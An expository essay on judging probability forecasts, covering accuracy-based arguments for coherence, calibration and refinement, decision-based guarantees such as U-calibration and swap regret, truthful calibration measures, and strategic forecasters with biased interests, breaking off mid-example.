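The philosophers James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew would judge the belief about the sand by its accuracy, like any other belief. If the number of grains is even, a person who is 0.99 sure that it is odd has a worse belief than a person who is 0.5 sure, although neither will ever lose money over it. Epistemic value is what makes a belief good as a belief, apart from its uses. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), calls accuracy the one epistemic value "about which there can be no serious dispute", but he leaves room for others. Pettigrew, in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2018), defends the stronger claim that accuracy is the only epistemic value a belief has.

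Pettigrew starts from the perfect set of beliefs, with probability 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood. Beliefs are better the closer they are to this ideal. He measures the distance by adding up the squared errors, which is the Brier score applied to beliefs instead of reports. Joyce starts with a weaker condition, *truth-directedness*. If one person's beliefs are at least as close to the truth as another's on every proposition, and closer on some, the first person's beliefs must get the better score.

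Calibration fails even this condition, so Joyce rejects it as a standard. Suppose it rains on the first of two days and not on the second. A forecaster who is 50% confident of rain on both days is perfectly calibrated. Her colleague is 60% confident on the first day and 40% confident on the second, so he is closer to the truth both times. But he is badly calibrated, because it rained on all of his 60% days and none of his 40% days.

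### Beliefs that do worse in every outcome

The accuracy view's best-known argument concerns *coherence*, which means obeying the laws of probability. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5 is incoherent, because the two add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Lowering each by 0.1 makes the forecast more accurate whether or not it rains. The Brier score, here the sum of the squared errors for the two propositions, falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if it rains and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't.

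| Beliefs in rain and in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The second pair is closer to the truth whatever the weather turns out to be, so it *accuracy-dominates* the first. The forecaster can know this without looking at any weather charts.

A drawing shows why this always works. Each pair of beliefs is a point in a square, with the belief in rain on the horizontal axis and the belief in no rain on the vertical axis. The two possible truths are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the diagonal between them. The Brier score is the squared distance from the point to the true corner. If a point is off the diagonal, the perpendicular from it meets the diagonal at a point that is closer to both corners. By Pythagoras, moving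 there lowers the Brier score by the squared length of the perpendicular, here 0.02, whichever corner is true. If a point is on the diagonal, any move that brings it closer to one corner takes it farther from the other.

The same is true of other kinds of incoherence. Suppose someone gives heavy rain a probability of 0.6 and rain of any kind 0.4. Heavy rain is a kind of rain, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Giving both 0.5 would score 0.50 in every case, while her probabilities score 0.52 if it rains heavily or stays dry and 0.72 if it rains lightly.

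Pettigrew credits de Finetti with first noticing the mathematical fact, and Joyce with generalising it in 1998 and turning it into an argument about rational belief. The argument needs a measure of accuracy and the rule that it is irrational to hold one set of beliefs when another is certain to be better. Ramsey and de Finetti had defended the same laws with an argument about betting. A person who pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, spends $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) points out that accuracy arguments, unlike betting arguments, appeal only to epistemic value. They would apply equally to someone who never bets.

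The rival evidentialist school holds that a belief should match the evidence, and doubts that accuracy can explain why. Pettigrew replies by deriving the main rules for handling evidence from accuracy. Suppose a forecaster knows that the objective chance of rain is between 0.7 and 0.9, yet believes rain to degree 0.98. If the chance is c, her expected Brier score exceeds the unavoidable minimum by (c − 0.98)². A belief of 0.9 would exceed it by only (c − 0.9)², so 0.9 is more accurate in expectation for every chance she thinks possible.

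### Closeness to the truth is not enough

These arguments use squared errors. Suppose instead that we measure inaccuracy by adding up the plain distances from the truth. In the rain example the two pairs of beliefs now tie, at 0.8 on a wet day and 1.2 on a dry one. With three possibilities the result is much worse. Imagine an urn with equal numbers of red, white and blue balls, from which someone will draw one. The sensible beliefs are 1/3 for each colour. Whichever colour comes out, the errors are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, a total of 4/3. A person who gives every colour a probability of 0 has one error of 1 and two of 0, a total of 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* explains with the same numbers, incoherent beliefs here dominate coherent ones. (Under the Brier score the order is right, with 2/3 for the sensible beliefs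 and 1 for the others.)

Absolute error is truth-directed, so we can't exclude it just by saying that beliefs should be close to the truth. Norton (2021), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, shows how sensitive the dominance result is to the choice of measure. He raises each error to some power n and then adds them. Suppose a person has the same belief in each colour in the urn. Her score is then the same whichever ball comes out, and we can work out which belief makes it lowest.

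| Power n | Best common belief in each colour | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.24 |

Only n = 2 gives coherent beliefs. Norton notes that the proof would fail even at n = 1.99 or 2.01, though the best beliefs would then be only slightly incoherent.

Joyce uses a die instead of an urn, and thinks the example is reason enough to reject absolute error, since that measure favours giving every face a probability of zero. He also uses an archery analogy to answer Patrick Maher, who had defended absolute error as the natural measure. An arrow 9 inches below the centre of the target and 2 inches to the right has a total error of 11 inches, while one 6 inches below and 6 to the right has a total error of 12. But the first arrow is farther from the centre, and archers use round targets, so distance from the centre is what matters.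 The analogy supports Joyce only if beliefs are like arrows in this respect. Pettigrew, who wrote the encyclopedia's account, makes a similar complaint about his own earlier work with Hannes Leitgeb, which assumed ordinary straight-line distance and so excluded absolute error "essentially by fiat".

### Defending propriety without users

A pragmatist can dismiss absolute error because no sensible user's losses take that form. The accuracy view needs a reason that doesn't depend on decisions, and the usual one is that a person should not expect other beliefs to be more accurate than her own. Absolute error gives a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 a reason to report 1. If it is also used to measure the accuracy of her beliefs, she has a reason to become certain of rain without having learned anything about the weather. Joyce, who adapts this argument from Allan Gibbard,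 compares her position to that of someone who thinks "it is raining, but I don't believe it". He calls beliefs *immodest* if their holder expects them to be more accurate than any alternative.

If all coherent beliefs are to be immodest, the measure of accuracy must be strictly proper. Joyce argues that they should all be immodest because, for any coherent set of probabilities, a person could learn that these are the objective chances and know nothing else that bears on the matter. She ought then to adopt them as her beliefs, so no measure of accuracy should rule them out in advance. The encyclopedia reports two objections. Alan Hájek doubts that every coherent set of beliefs could be a set of chances, since people also have beliefs about the chances themselves, and it isn't obvious that such propositions have chances. The encyclopedia adds that the same doubt could extend to propositions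 of ethics or mathematics. The second objection is that Joyce's reasoning would also protect some incoherent beliefs. If a mischievous god told someone that certain incoherent beliefs were the only rational response to her evidence, no measure should rule those out either, unless we had already decided that only coherent beliefs can be rational.

Another defence, by Robert Williams and Pettigrew, builds on a remark of Ramsey's about toadstools. Ramsey thought that if someone must have the same degree of belief that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best degree is the proportion that are. Suppose two out of three are unwholesome and the shared degree of belief is b. The total absolute error is 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is lowest at b = 1. The total squared error is 2(1 − b)² + b², which is lowest at b = 2/3, as Ramsey wanted. Williams and Pettigrew prove that, among continuous measures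 that add up the errors on separate propositions, those that pass this test are exactly the strictly proper ones. This seems the most persuasive of the defences, because the test is easy to accept before one knows what it implies. A sceptic can still object that proportions themselves obey the laws of probability, so a test that rewards matching them already favours coherence.

### Norton's charge of circularity

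Norton's general complaint is that using strictly proper rules to prove that beliefs must be probabilities assumes the conclusion. Meteorologists and economists designed these rules for people whose forecasts were already probabilities, and he doesn't object to that use. He also observes that the rules make honesty best only for people with coherent beliefs, and that an incoherent person does better to misreport. If the forecaster who gives rain 0.7 and no rain 0.5 weights the two outcomes by those numbers and is scored by the Brier rule, her best report is about 0.58 and 0.42, which are her numbers scaled to add up to 1.

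Norton also denies that Joyce's request to leave room for every coherent belief is as modest as it sounds. Joyce proves that if a measure is truth-directed, finite and continuous, and no coherent set of beliefs ever does as badly as some alternative in every outcome, then for every incoherent set, some coherent set dominates it. Joyce thinks this requires granting very little, since hardly anyone would call a coherent set of beliefs irrational in all circumstances. Norton objects that a sceptic could make the same request for some incoherent beliefs, and the two requests cannot both succeed. Norton also rejects the claim that zeros for all three colours are absurd. In the Shafer–Dempster theory, an alternative to probability, a zero can express a lack of support for a proposition rather than certainty that it is false.

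One possible reply is that immodesty makes no sense for incoherent beliefs, because they do not yield proper expectations. Norton himself says that the analysis "stalls" there. Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, answers this reply with a method for valuing bets with incoherent beliefs. A bet is worth its lowest payoff plus, for each higher payoff, the increase over the next lower one multiplied by the belief that the bet will pay more than that lower amount. The forecaster with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.5 then values the two rain tickets at 70 and 50 cents separately but at exactly $1 together, so she does not pay $1.20 for a sure dollar. She can use the same method to value sets of beliefs by their accuracy, and if immodesty is a virtue, she will want her own beliefs to be immodest. They cannot be immodest under any measure by which a coherent set dominates them,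 because she would then prefer that set. Pruss concludes that the accuracy arguments give some support to coherence, but not much.

The objection weakens the proof of coherence more than it weakens the case for propriety. Most users take for granted that a forecaster who gives rain 0.7 gives no rain 0.3. If we grant this, the argument from immodesty assumes nothing that Joyce and Norton disagree about. But Pruss points out a gap in the argument. We may think it wrong to change one's mind without evidence, yet treat this as a separate rule of rationality that doesn't have to be built into the measure of accuracy.

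Defenders of this view must also choose which strictly proper measure to use. Aaron Bronfman objected that different measures may recommend different replacements for the same incoherent beliefs, so that no single replacement is better on all of them. Joyce answers that one measure is correct in any given context, and for pure accuracy he favours the Brier score. He relies partly on Selten's argument that if one of two theories is true, the error of believing the other should be the same whichever one is true. Norton sees no need for this symmetry, since only one of the two theories is true.

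### When the truer belief earns less

The more accurate of two beliefs can be the less useful one, which is a reason to assess accuracy separately from usefulness. A pragmatist may doubt the need for this, since Schervish's theorem already derives proper rules from users' losses, and accurate beliefs seem worth having because they lead to good decisions. On that view, accuracy is at best a stand-in for usefulness.

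Pruss (2021), in *When truth makes you do less well*, gives an example with a secret number that is 1, 2 or 3. One person assigns these values probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another assigns 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The number is in fact 1, so the second person's beliefs are truer. Each person may choose one of two games.

| | Number is 1 | Number is 2 | Number is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | $2 | $1,100 | $1,000 |
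| Second game | $1 | $1,000 | $1,100 |

The first person expects $531 from the first game and $520.50 from the second, so he plays the first and wins $2. The second person expects $311.40 and $320.70, so she plays the second and wins $1. Grading beliefs by winnings is a proper rule, for the same reason that a sensible user's loss is, but it ranks the second person's beliefs lower even though they are truer. Pruss adds that including a tiny multiple of the Brier score makes the rule strictly proper without changing the ranking.

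The second person does worse because the choice between the games depends mostly on whether 2 is more likely than 3. Both are false, and moving probability from one of them to the truth changed their ratio. A yes-or-no event has only one false possibility, so under any proper rule, moving a belief in rain towards the truth never worsens the score.

Pruss says he is undecided about whether a good rule must be truth-directed. But the example shows that propriety and closeness to the truth are separate requirements, and that a grade based on decisions need not measure accuracy. Someone hiring an adviser for these two games has reason to judge candidates by their winnings, but someone who wants to know the number should prefer the second person's beliefs.

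### From what to believe to what to say

Joyce says explicitly that his scores apply to beliefs and not to public reports. If a forecaster has good grounds for believing 0.7 but announces 0.9, her belief is still accurate, and the accuracy view gives no reason to object to the announcement. The announcement would violate a duty to say what one believes, but that duty does not follow from the value of accurate beliefs.

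We come closer to the spirit of the view if we assume that the forecaster wants her listeners to have accurate beliefs. Suppose they adopt whatever probability she announces, and her announcement doesn't affect the weather. If she measures accuracy by the Brier score, she expects an honest report to make their beliefs most accurate, so she tells them the truth. If she measures it by absolute error and thinks rain is more likely than not, she expects a report of 1 to make their beliefs most accurate, so she claims to be certain of rain for their benefit.

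## The view that a forecast should be safe for every user

A weather service that can't find out its readers' thresholds can still try to issue forecasts that are safe for every reader. On this third view, a reader who hears a good forecast of 0.3 should be able to plan as if the chance of rain were 0.3, whatever her losses, and not regret it later.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what we compare the user's losses with. One benchmark is what she would have lost by ignoring the forecasts and doing the same thing every day. A more demanding one is what she would have lost if she had known how often it really rains after each report.

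### What calibration guarantees

A calibrated forecaster passes even the harder test. Take all the days on which he reports r. It rains on a share r of them, so a user who takes action a on those days loses on average

r·L(a, 1) + (1 − r)·L(a, 0).

When she took the report at face value, she calculated this same number and chose the action that made it lowest, so no other single action would have served her better on those days. The same argument holds for every report and every user. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, likewise describe calibration as the property that lets people accept predictions at face value.

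A user's *swap regret* is how much less she would have lost if she had known how often the event follows each report and acted on that frequency instead. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) describes it as the gain from recalibrating the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 0.3 on days when it rains half the time. A user with a threshold of 0.4 takes no precautions and loses 0.6 on each rainy day, an average of 0.30 a day. If she had known the true frequency, she would have taken precautions and lost 0.4 on each dry day, an average of 0.20, so her swap regret is 0.10 a day. Any miscalibrated report harms some possible user, because a threshold can always fall between the report and the frequency. Forecasts are therefore calibrated if and only if no possible user has swap regret, a result that *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) credits to a 1997 paper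 by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra.

### Calibrated but uninformative

The guarantee doesn't depend on how much a user learns. A forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every morning can offer it, although DeGroot and Fienberg call him "clearly useless".

They rank calibrated forecasters by *refinement*. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone who hears only the first forecaster's reports could turn them into reports like the second's, by merging numbers or randomly replacing them. Forecasters A and B each recognise only one of three equally common kinds of day, so A says 0.1 or 0.7 and B says 0.3 or 0.9. Forecaster C recognises all three kinds and reports their true chances of rain, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Replacing C's 0.5 and 0.9 with 0.7 gives A's reports, and replacing her 0.1 and 0.5 with 0.3 gives B's, so C is more refined than either. But nobody could produce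 A's reports from B's or B's from A's, so refinement does not rank A against B.

Refinement matters to users because of a theorem that DeGroot and Fienberg take from the mathematics of inequalities. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another exactly when the average of every convex function over her reports is at least as high as over his. Savage showed that each proper payment rule has a convex curve, and that a calibrated forecaster's average payment is the average height of that curve at her reports. The more refined forecaster's average payment is therefore at least as high under every proper rule, and no user loses more on average with her, so every user can safely switch from A or B to C.

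Requiring calibration can also exclude good forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg warn that the average of two calibrated forecasts need not be calibrated. For example, the average of A and B is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the three kinds of day, but it rains on only 10% of the days given 0.2. Yet the average lets a user distinguish all three kinds of day, which neither A nor B does alone.

DeGroot and Fienberg show that the overall score under any proper rule splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. Let f be the frequency of rain after a given report r. For the Brier score, the calibration part is the average of (r − f)² and the refinement part is the average of f(1 − f).

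| Forecaster | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| A or B alone | 0 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Average of A and B | 0.007 | 0.143 | 0.150 |
| C | 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

The average of A and B is the only miscalibrated forecaster in the table, and it comes second. A user who learned from its record to read 0.2 as 0.1 and 0.8 as 0.9 would have everything C offers.

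### A guarantee weaker than calibration

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that forecasts with a good Brier score can still serve some users badly. A service therefore can't protect all its users by promising a good Brier score instead of calibration, even if calibration excludes some good forecasts. In the paper's example, it rains on half the days, and a forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days. His average Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 0.5. A user with a threshold of 0.1 loses 0.1 when she takes precautions on a dry day and 0.9 when she is caught in the rain without them. If she trusts him, she takes needless precautions on 10% of days and gets caught in the rain on another 10%, so her average daily loss is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.10. If she ignored him and took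 precautions every day, she would lose 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a good score under any other bounded proper rule wouldn't protect every user either.

One way to judge whether a forecast is safe for every user is to look at the worst-off user. A user's *external regret* is her total loss from following the forecasts minus her total loss from following the *base rate*, the frequency of the event over the whole period. The *U-calibration error* is the largest external regret of any user whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Every proper rule is a weighted mixture of single thresholds, so checking only the users with one threshold gives this error to within a factor of two.

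Calibrated forecasts have a low U-calibration error. To compute a forecaster's *calibration error*, we group the days by the number the forecaster stated, take the absolute difference between the sum of the reports and the number of wet days in each group, and add up these differences. Kleinberg and colleagues show that no user's external regret exceeds four times the calibration error.

The converse fails, as another of their examples shows. It rains for 50 days and then stays dry for 50, and the forecaster always reports the frequency of rain so far. His reports start at 1 and fall towards 0.5 during the dry spell, so on those days they are all too high by at least 0.5. Yet a user with a threshold of 0.8 does about as well with these reports as she would have with the base rate of 0.5. She takes unnecessary precautions on about the first 12 dry days and loses about 10 in total. With the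 base rate, she would have been unprotected on 50 wet days, losing 0.2 on each, which also totals 10. Over long periods, the two losses are about equal at every threshold.

### What a forecaster who knows nothing can promise

U-calibration, the weaker guarantee, is easier to give than calibration. Researchers compare the two in a worst case, where the forecaster knows only past weather and an opponent chooses the outcomes to make his error large. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that he can keep his total calibration error over T days to the order of T^(2/3). Qiao and Zhao (2025) report in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that later work has improved this slightly and proved that no method can do better than about T^0.544. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method that keeps the U-calibration error to the order of √T. Over 10,000 days, leaving out constant factors, T^(2/3)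 is about 464, T^0.544 is about 150 and √T is 100.

Their forecaster draws each report at random from a distribution around the frequency of rain so far, and the distribution narrows over time. Its width is set so that a user with any one threshold takes precautions as often as she would if she ran a standard learning algorithm on her own losses. The randomness is necessary because, if the opponent could predict the reports, he would choose dry weather whenever the report was 0.5 or more and rain whenever it was lower.

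This forecaster never looks at a weather chart. Over time, his users do about as well as people who knew the base rate from the start, and they are safe only in that sense. The guarantee is a reason to trust a forecaster not to do harm, but it isn't evidence that he knows anything about tomorrow's weather.

This standard also leaves some users with swap regret. Suppose half of all days have a 0.9 chance of rain and half have a 0.1 chance, and a timid forecaster reports 0.8 and 0.2. No user does worse with his reports than with the base rate. But a user with a threshold of 0.85 never takes precautions, and on the wetter days she loses 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 on average, when taking precautions would have reduced this to 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085. Kleinberg and colleagues think swap regret matters mainly when someone controls the event and cares what the user does, as in a game, and they doubt that it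 matters for the weather. Their case is good for users who keep records and can correct the timid forecaster's reports themselves, but a visitor who sees only today's report can't make that correction.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, propose a measure that protects the visitor too. Their *Calibration Decision Loss* is the largest swap regret of any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) reports that, for yes-or-no events, Hu and Wu's method keeps this loss to the order of √T, apart from logarithmic factors, which is lower than any method can guarantee for calibration error.

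Calibration error and swap regret are zero for the same forecasts, but otherwise they can differ in size, because calibration error adds up small mistakes at every report, while a single user loses only from those near her threshold. Suppose a forecaster uses nine reports equally often, 0.11, 0.21 and so on up to 0.91, and each is 0.01 too high. His average calibration error is 0.01. A user with one threshold acts wrongly after at most one of the nine reports and loses at most 0.01 each time, so her swap regret is at most about 0.001 a day. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) states that, in general, low calibration error ensures low swap regret for every user, but low swap regret for every user ensures only that the squared calibration errors are small.

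### Events with many outcomes

Calibration soon becomes impractical as the number of outcomes rises above two. Suppose a forecaster divides tomorrow's maximum temperature into ten bands and gives each a probability in whole tenths. He can give 92,378 different forecasts, and checking his calibration would require many days of data for each one he uses. Zhao and colleagues (2021) note in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that the data required grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

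*Decision calibration* requires only that a chosen set of users cannot tell the predicted probabilities from the true ones by the results of their decisions. If the set includes every possible user, this is the same as full calibration. If it includes only users who choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes, but the guarantee does not cover users with more actions than that limit. In tests on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, adjusting a neural network's probabilities for decision calibration led to better decisions than existing methods did. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) adds that decision calibration is also computationally inefficient, even for users with just two actions.

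Users' regret is easier to limit when it is measured against the base rate, the weaker comparison. For K possible outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues keep this external regret to the order of K√T, whereas existing calibration methods guarantee only T^(K/(K+1)). Their guarantee is slightly weaker than the one they give for yes-or-no events, because it bounds each user's expected regret but not the expected regret of whichever user turns out worst off.

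### A perfect record from dishonest reports

The discussion so far takes the reports as given, but a forecaster may report differently if he knows that someone will check his calibration. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.5 on day 1, 0 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. An honest forecaster reports these probabilities. His last two reports are perfect, but day 1 is the only day in the group given 0.5, so that group's error is 0.5 whether or not it rains.

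A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 on day 1, but lets that day's weather decide when he says it again. If it rains on day 1, he says 0.5 on day 2, which he knows will be dry. If day 1 is dry, he waits and says 0.5 on day 3, which he knows will be wet. Either way, he has said 0.5 on two days and it has rained on one of them.

| Day 1 | Honest reports | Calibration error | Strategic reports | Calibration error |
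|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 |
| Dry | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0 |

His record is now perfect, but his advice is worse because, after a wet first day, a user with a threshold of 0.3 takes precautions on a day that the forecaster knows will be dry. The Brier score penalizes this, giving him a total of 0.50 instead of the 0.25 he would get by reporting honestly.

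*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) repeats this three-day example many times. The honest forecaster's errors then partly cancel, because some of the uncertain days are wet and others dry. After 10,000 repetitions, the number of wet first days will typically differ from 5,000 by about 40, so his total error is about 40 over 30,000 days. The strategic forecaster's total error is still zero, so he always looks better, but only by a tiny amount per day.

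The gain from misreporting can be much larger. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Each honest report then forms its own group, and since the outcome is 0 or 1, the error is at least 1/3 every time. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an average error that shrinks towards zero as events accumulate. Grouping similar reports together does not remove the problem. Hartline and colleagues show that, under all the calibration measures known before theirs, a forecaster who replaces every report with the average of his reports never gets a worse result, whatever the outcomes, even though he discards his information about individual events.

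The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld warned in 1985 that scoring forecasters on short-run calibration tempts them to hedge. He also thought that long-run calibration could not settle which of two forecasters to believe, because anyone with coherent probabilities is almost sure that her own forecasts will be calibrated.

U-calibration can also reward misreporting, even though honest reports minimise the expected loss of every sensible user, because the worst-off user is picked after the weather is known. Consider a single day with a report r, and users with one threshold each. If it rains, the worst-off user has a threshold just above r, took no precautions and loses about 1 − r. If it stays dry, she has a threshold just below r, took unnecessary precautions and loses about r. The base rate for a single day is the outcome itself, so she would have lost nothing by following it, and her regret is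 the distance between report and outcome. This is the absolute-error rule, under which a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best to report 1. The problem can also occur over long sequences. Qiao and Zhao find cases in which a strategic forecaster keeps the U-calibration error to the order of √T, while an honest one has an error proportional to T.

### The search for a truthful measure

Haghtalab and colleagues want a calibration measure to be truthful, complete and sound. It is *truthful* if honest reports minimise the expected error, *complete* if the average error of correct probabilities goes to zero over time, and *sound* if the average error of systematically wrong probabilities does not. Proper scoring rules are truthful and sound but not complete. For a fair coin, the correct report of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every flip, so the average stays at 0.25. A user who sees only that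 average can't tell whether the forecaster was bad or the event was hard to predict.

Haghtalab and colleagues start from *smooth calibration error*, which treats nearby reports almost as one group, so tiny changes in a report have little effect on the error. They then imagine keeping each day with probability one half, computing the error on the days kept, and averaging over all possible selections. The strategic forecaster can no longer rely on a later error to cancel an earlier one, because a selection may include only one of the two days.

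The three-day example shows the effect even with ordinary groups. The honest forecaster's error is 0.5 if the selection includes day 1 and 0 otherwise, so his expected error is 0.25. The strategic forecaster makes two errors, which leave a total error of 0 if the selection includes both or neither, and 0.5 if it includes exactly one. Each case has probability one half, so his expected error is also 0.25, and misreporting no longer gives him an advantage.

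They prove that under their measure the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any strategy can achieve. This holds when outcomes arrive one at a time and depend on each other in any way. The measure is also complete and sound, and a forecaster who knows nothing can keep the error to the order of √T. But the constant multiple means that some misreports can still lower the expected error. Qiao and Zhao also point out that a low error on this measure gives users no meaningful guarantee about their losses.

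Qiao and Zhao try to restore that guarantee. They show that if outcomes arrive one at a time and their probabilities can take any values, no measure can at once be complete, limit every user's regret and come close to being truthful, because an arbitrarily small change in the report can flip a user's action. They avoid this problem by assuming that a little random noise disturbs each day's probability, so nobody can place the probabilities exactly at the point where an action flips.

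They propose *step calibration* for this setting. For each cutoff between 0 and 1, it compares the sum of the reports at or below the cutoff with the number of events on those days. The error is the largest absolute difference, again averaged over random selections of days. This error limits every user's external regret. When outcomes are independent, honest reporting has an error within a constant factor of the best strategy's. With the noise, the factor grows slowly as the noise gets smaller, and the guarantee also allows a small additive gap. Without the noise, an honest forecaster can still have a far larger error than a strategic one when outcomes depend on each other.

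Hartline and colleagues achieve exact truthfulness in a simpler setting, where the forecaster must state all his probabilities before seeing any outcome and the outcomes must be independent, as when a doctor assesses a batch of unrelated tumour scans. Their measure splits the reports into those below a cutoff q and the rest, sums r − x within each group, and squares each sum. The error is the total of the two squares, averaged over random values of q between 0 and 1 and divided by T².

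The proof relies on the fact that the variances of independent outcomes add up. In any group, the expected square is

(sum of r − p)² + sum of p(1 − p).

The first term is zero for honest reports. The second term, added over both groups, is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the events. This total doesn't depend on how the forecaster's reports group the events, so he cannot gain by moving events from one group to another. Older measures also divide by the size of each group, so he can gain under them by merging groups. Hartline and colleagues show that sorting the reports into groups of equal size fixes those measures too.

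However, honesty has only a slight advantage under the new measure. Suppose each of 100 events is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. An honest forecaster expects an error of 0.09/100 = 0.0009, while one who always says 0.5 expects 0.25/100 = 0.0025. The difference is 0.0016, and it is inversely proportional to the number of events. Under the average Brier score, the difference is 0.16 for any number of events. A forecaster judged by the new measure therefore has little incentive to gather information, although he no longer gains by hiding what he knows.

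It also fails when reports come one at a time. In the three-day example, the honest forecaster has an error of 0.25/9, or about 0.028, and the strategic one again gets zero. Hartline and colleagues left open whether any complete and sound measure could be perfectly truthful in that setting. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that none can, even under weak versions of completeness and soundness. It instead offers approximately truthful measures, which limit how much a strategic forecaster can gain, either as a fixed amount or as a multiple.

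An office that issues a forecast every day therefore can't pay its forecasters for calibration without sometimes rewarding a misreport. It can instead pay them by the Brier score and use the calibration record only to tell users how far to trust its forecasts. That works as long as the forecasters gain nothing from looking calibrated.

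## The view that forecasters report whatever serves their interests

Forecasters often gain from how their numbers look or from what people do with them. Game theorists therefore treat a report as an action that the forecaster chooses for all its effects. He may care about his score, risk, his rivals, his reputation and the decision the user is about to make. On this view, he reports honestly only when honesty serves him best, either by chance or because someone has designed his incentives that way.

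The simplest such interest is a stake in the decision that the forecast informs. Boutilier gives the example of a hiring committee whose members estimate how likely each candidate is to accept a job elsewhere. A member with a favourite candidate can misstate those chances so that the committee makes its offers in an order that suits her. Boutilier notes that decision makers often have to rely on experts even when they have a stake in the decision, especially inside organisations.

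### Advice that nobody grades

Suppose first that nobody scores the forecast. The mayor must choose a, the share of seats at her ceremony to put under cover. She wants a to match the chance of rain, p, and loses (a − p)². The forecaster knows p, but his cousin hires out the tents, so he wants a to be p + 0.1 and loses (a − p − 0.1)². The 0.1 is his *bias*. Before she hears from him, the mayor considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely.

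If she believed his report, he would add 0.1 to his belief. If she knew this and subtracted 0.1, he would add 0.2, and so on without end. So honest reports can't be part of an *equilibrium*, a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In every equilibrium of the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the adviser in effect divides the possible states (here the values of p) into intervals and reveals only which interval the true state is in.

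With a bias of 0.1, he can reveal at most whether p is below or above 0.3. The mayor covers 0.15 of the seats if he says "low" and 0.65 if he says "high", which are the midpoints of the two intervals. A forecaster with p = 0.3 would like her to cover 0.4, which is exactly halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so he is indifferent. He prefers 0.15 if his p is lower and 0.65 if it is higher, so he has no reason to lie about which side of 0.3 it is on.

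The same reasoning shows why he can't say more. At each cutoff, the share he wants has to lie halfway between the middles of the two neighbouring intervals, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Here the difference is 0.4, so three intervals would have lengths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. With a bias of 0.05, three intervals fit, with cutoffs at about 0.13 and 0.47. With a bias of 0.25 or more, he can reveal nothing. Under further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Their existence proof contained some incorrect statements, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

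The vagueness hurts the forecaster too. In the equilibrium with two intervals, the mayor's average loss is about 0.031 and his is about 0.041. If he always told the truth and she believed him, she would lose nothing and he would lose only 0.01. He would therefore commit to honesty before looking at the charts if he could, but once he has looked, he always wants her to cover a few more seats.

### A score and a kickback

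A score changes this by penalizing false reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most earlier theories of communication into two kinds. In one, advisers can say anything without penalty, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. In the other, they can withhold information but can't lie. A forecaster with a score falls between the two, because he can lie but is penalized for it. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, shows that as the penalty for misreporting shrinks, the outcome of his model comes arbitrarily close to the outcome with no penalty.

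Boutilier illustrates the problem with the mayor who must choose between the park and the banquet hall for a ceremony. Her weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she chooses the hall. Suppose the kickback is worth 0.04 on the Brier score's scale, and the mayor's threshold, her break-even probability, is 0.6. She books the hall if the reported probability reaches some bar, and the obvious bar is also 0.6.

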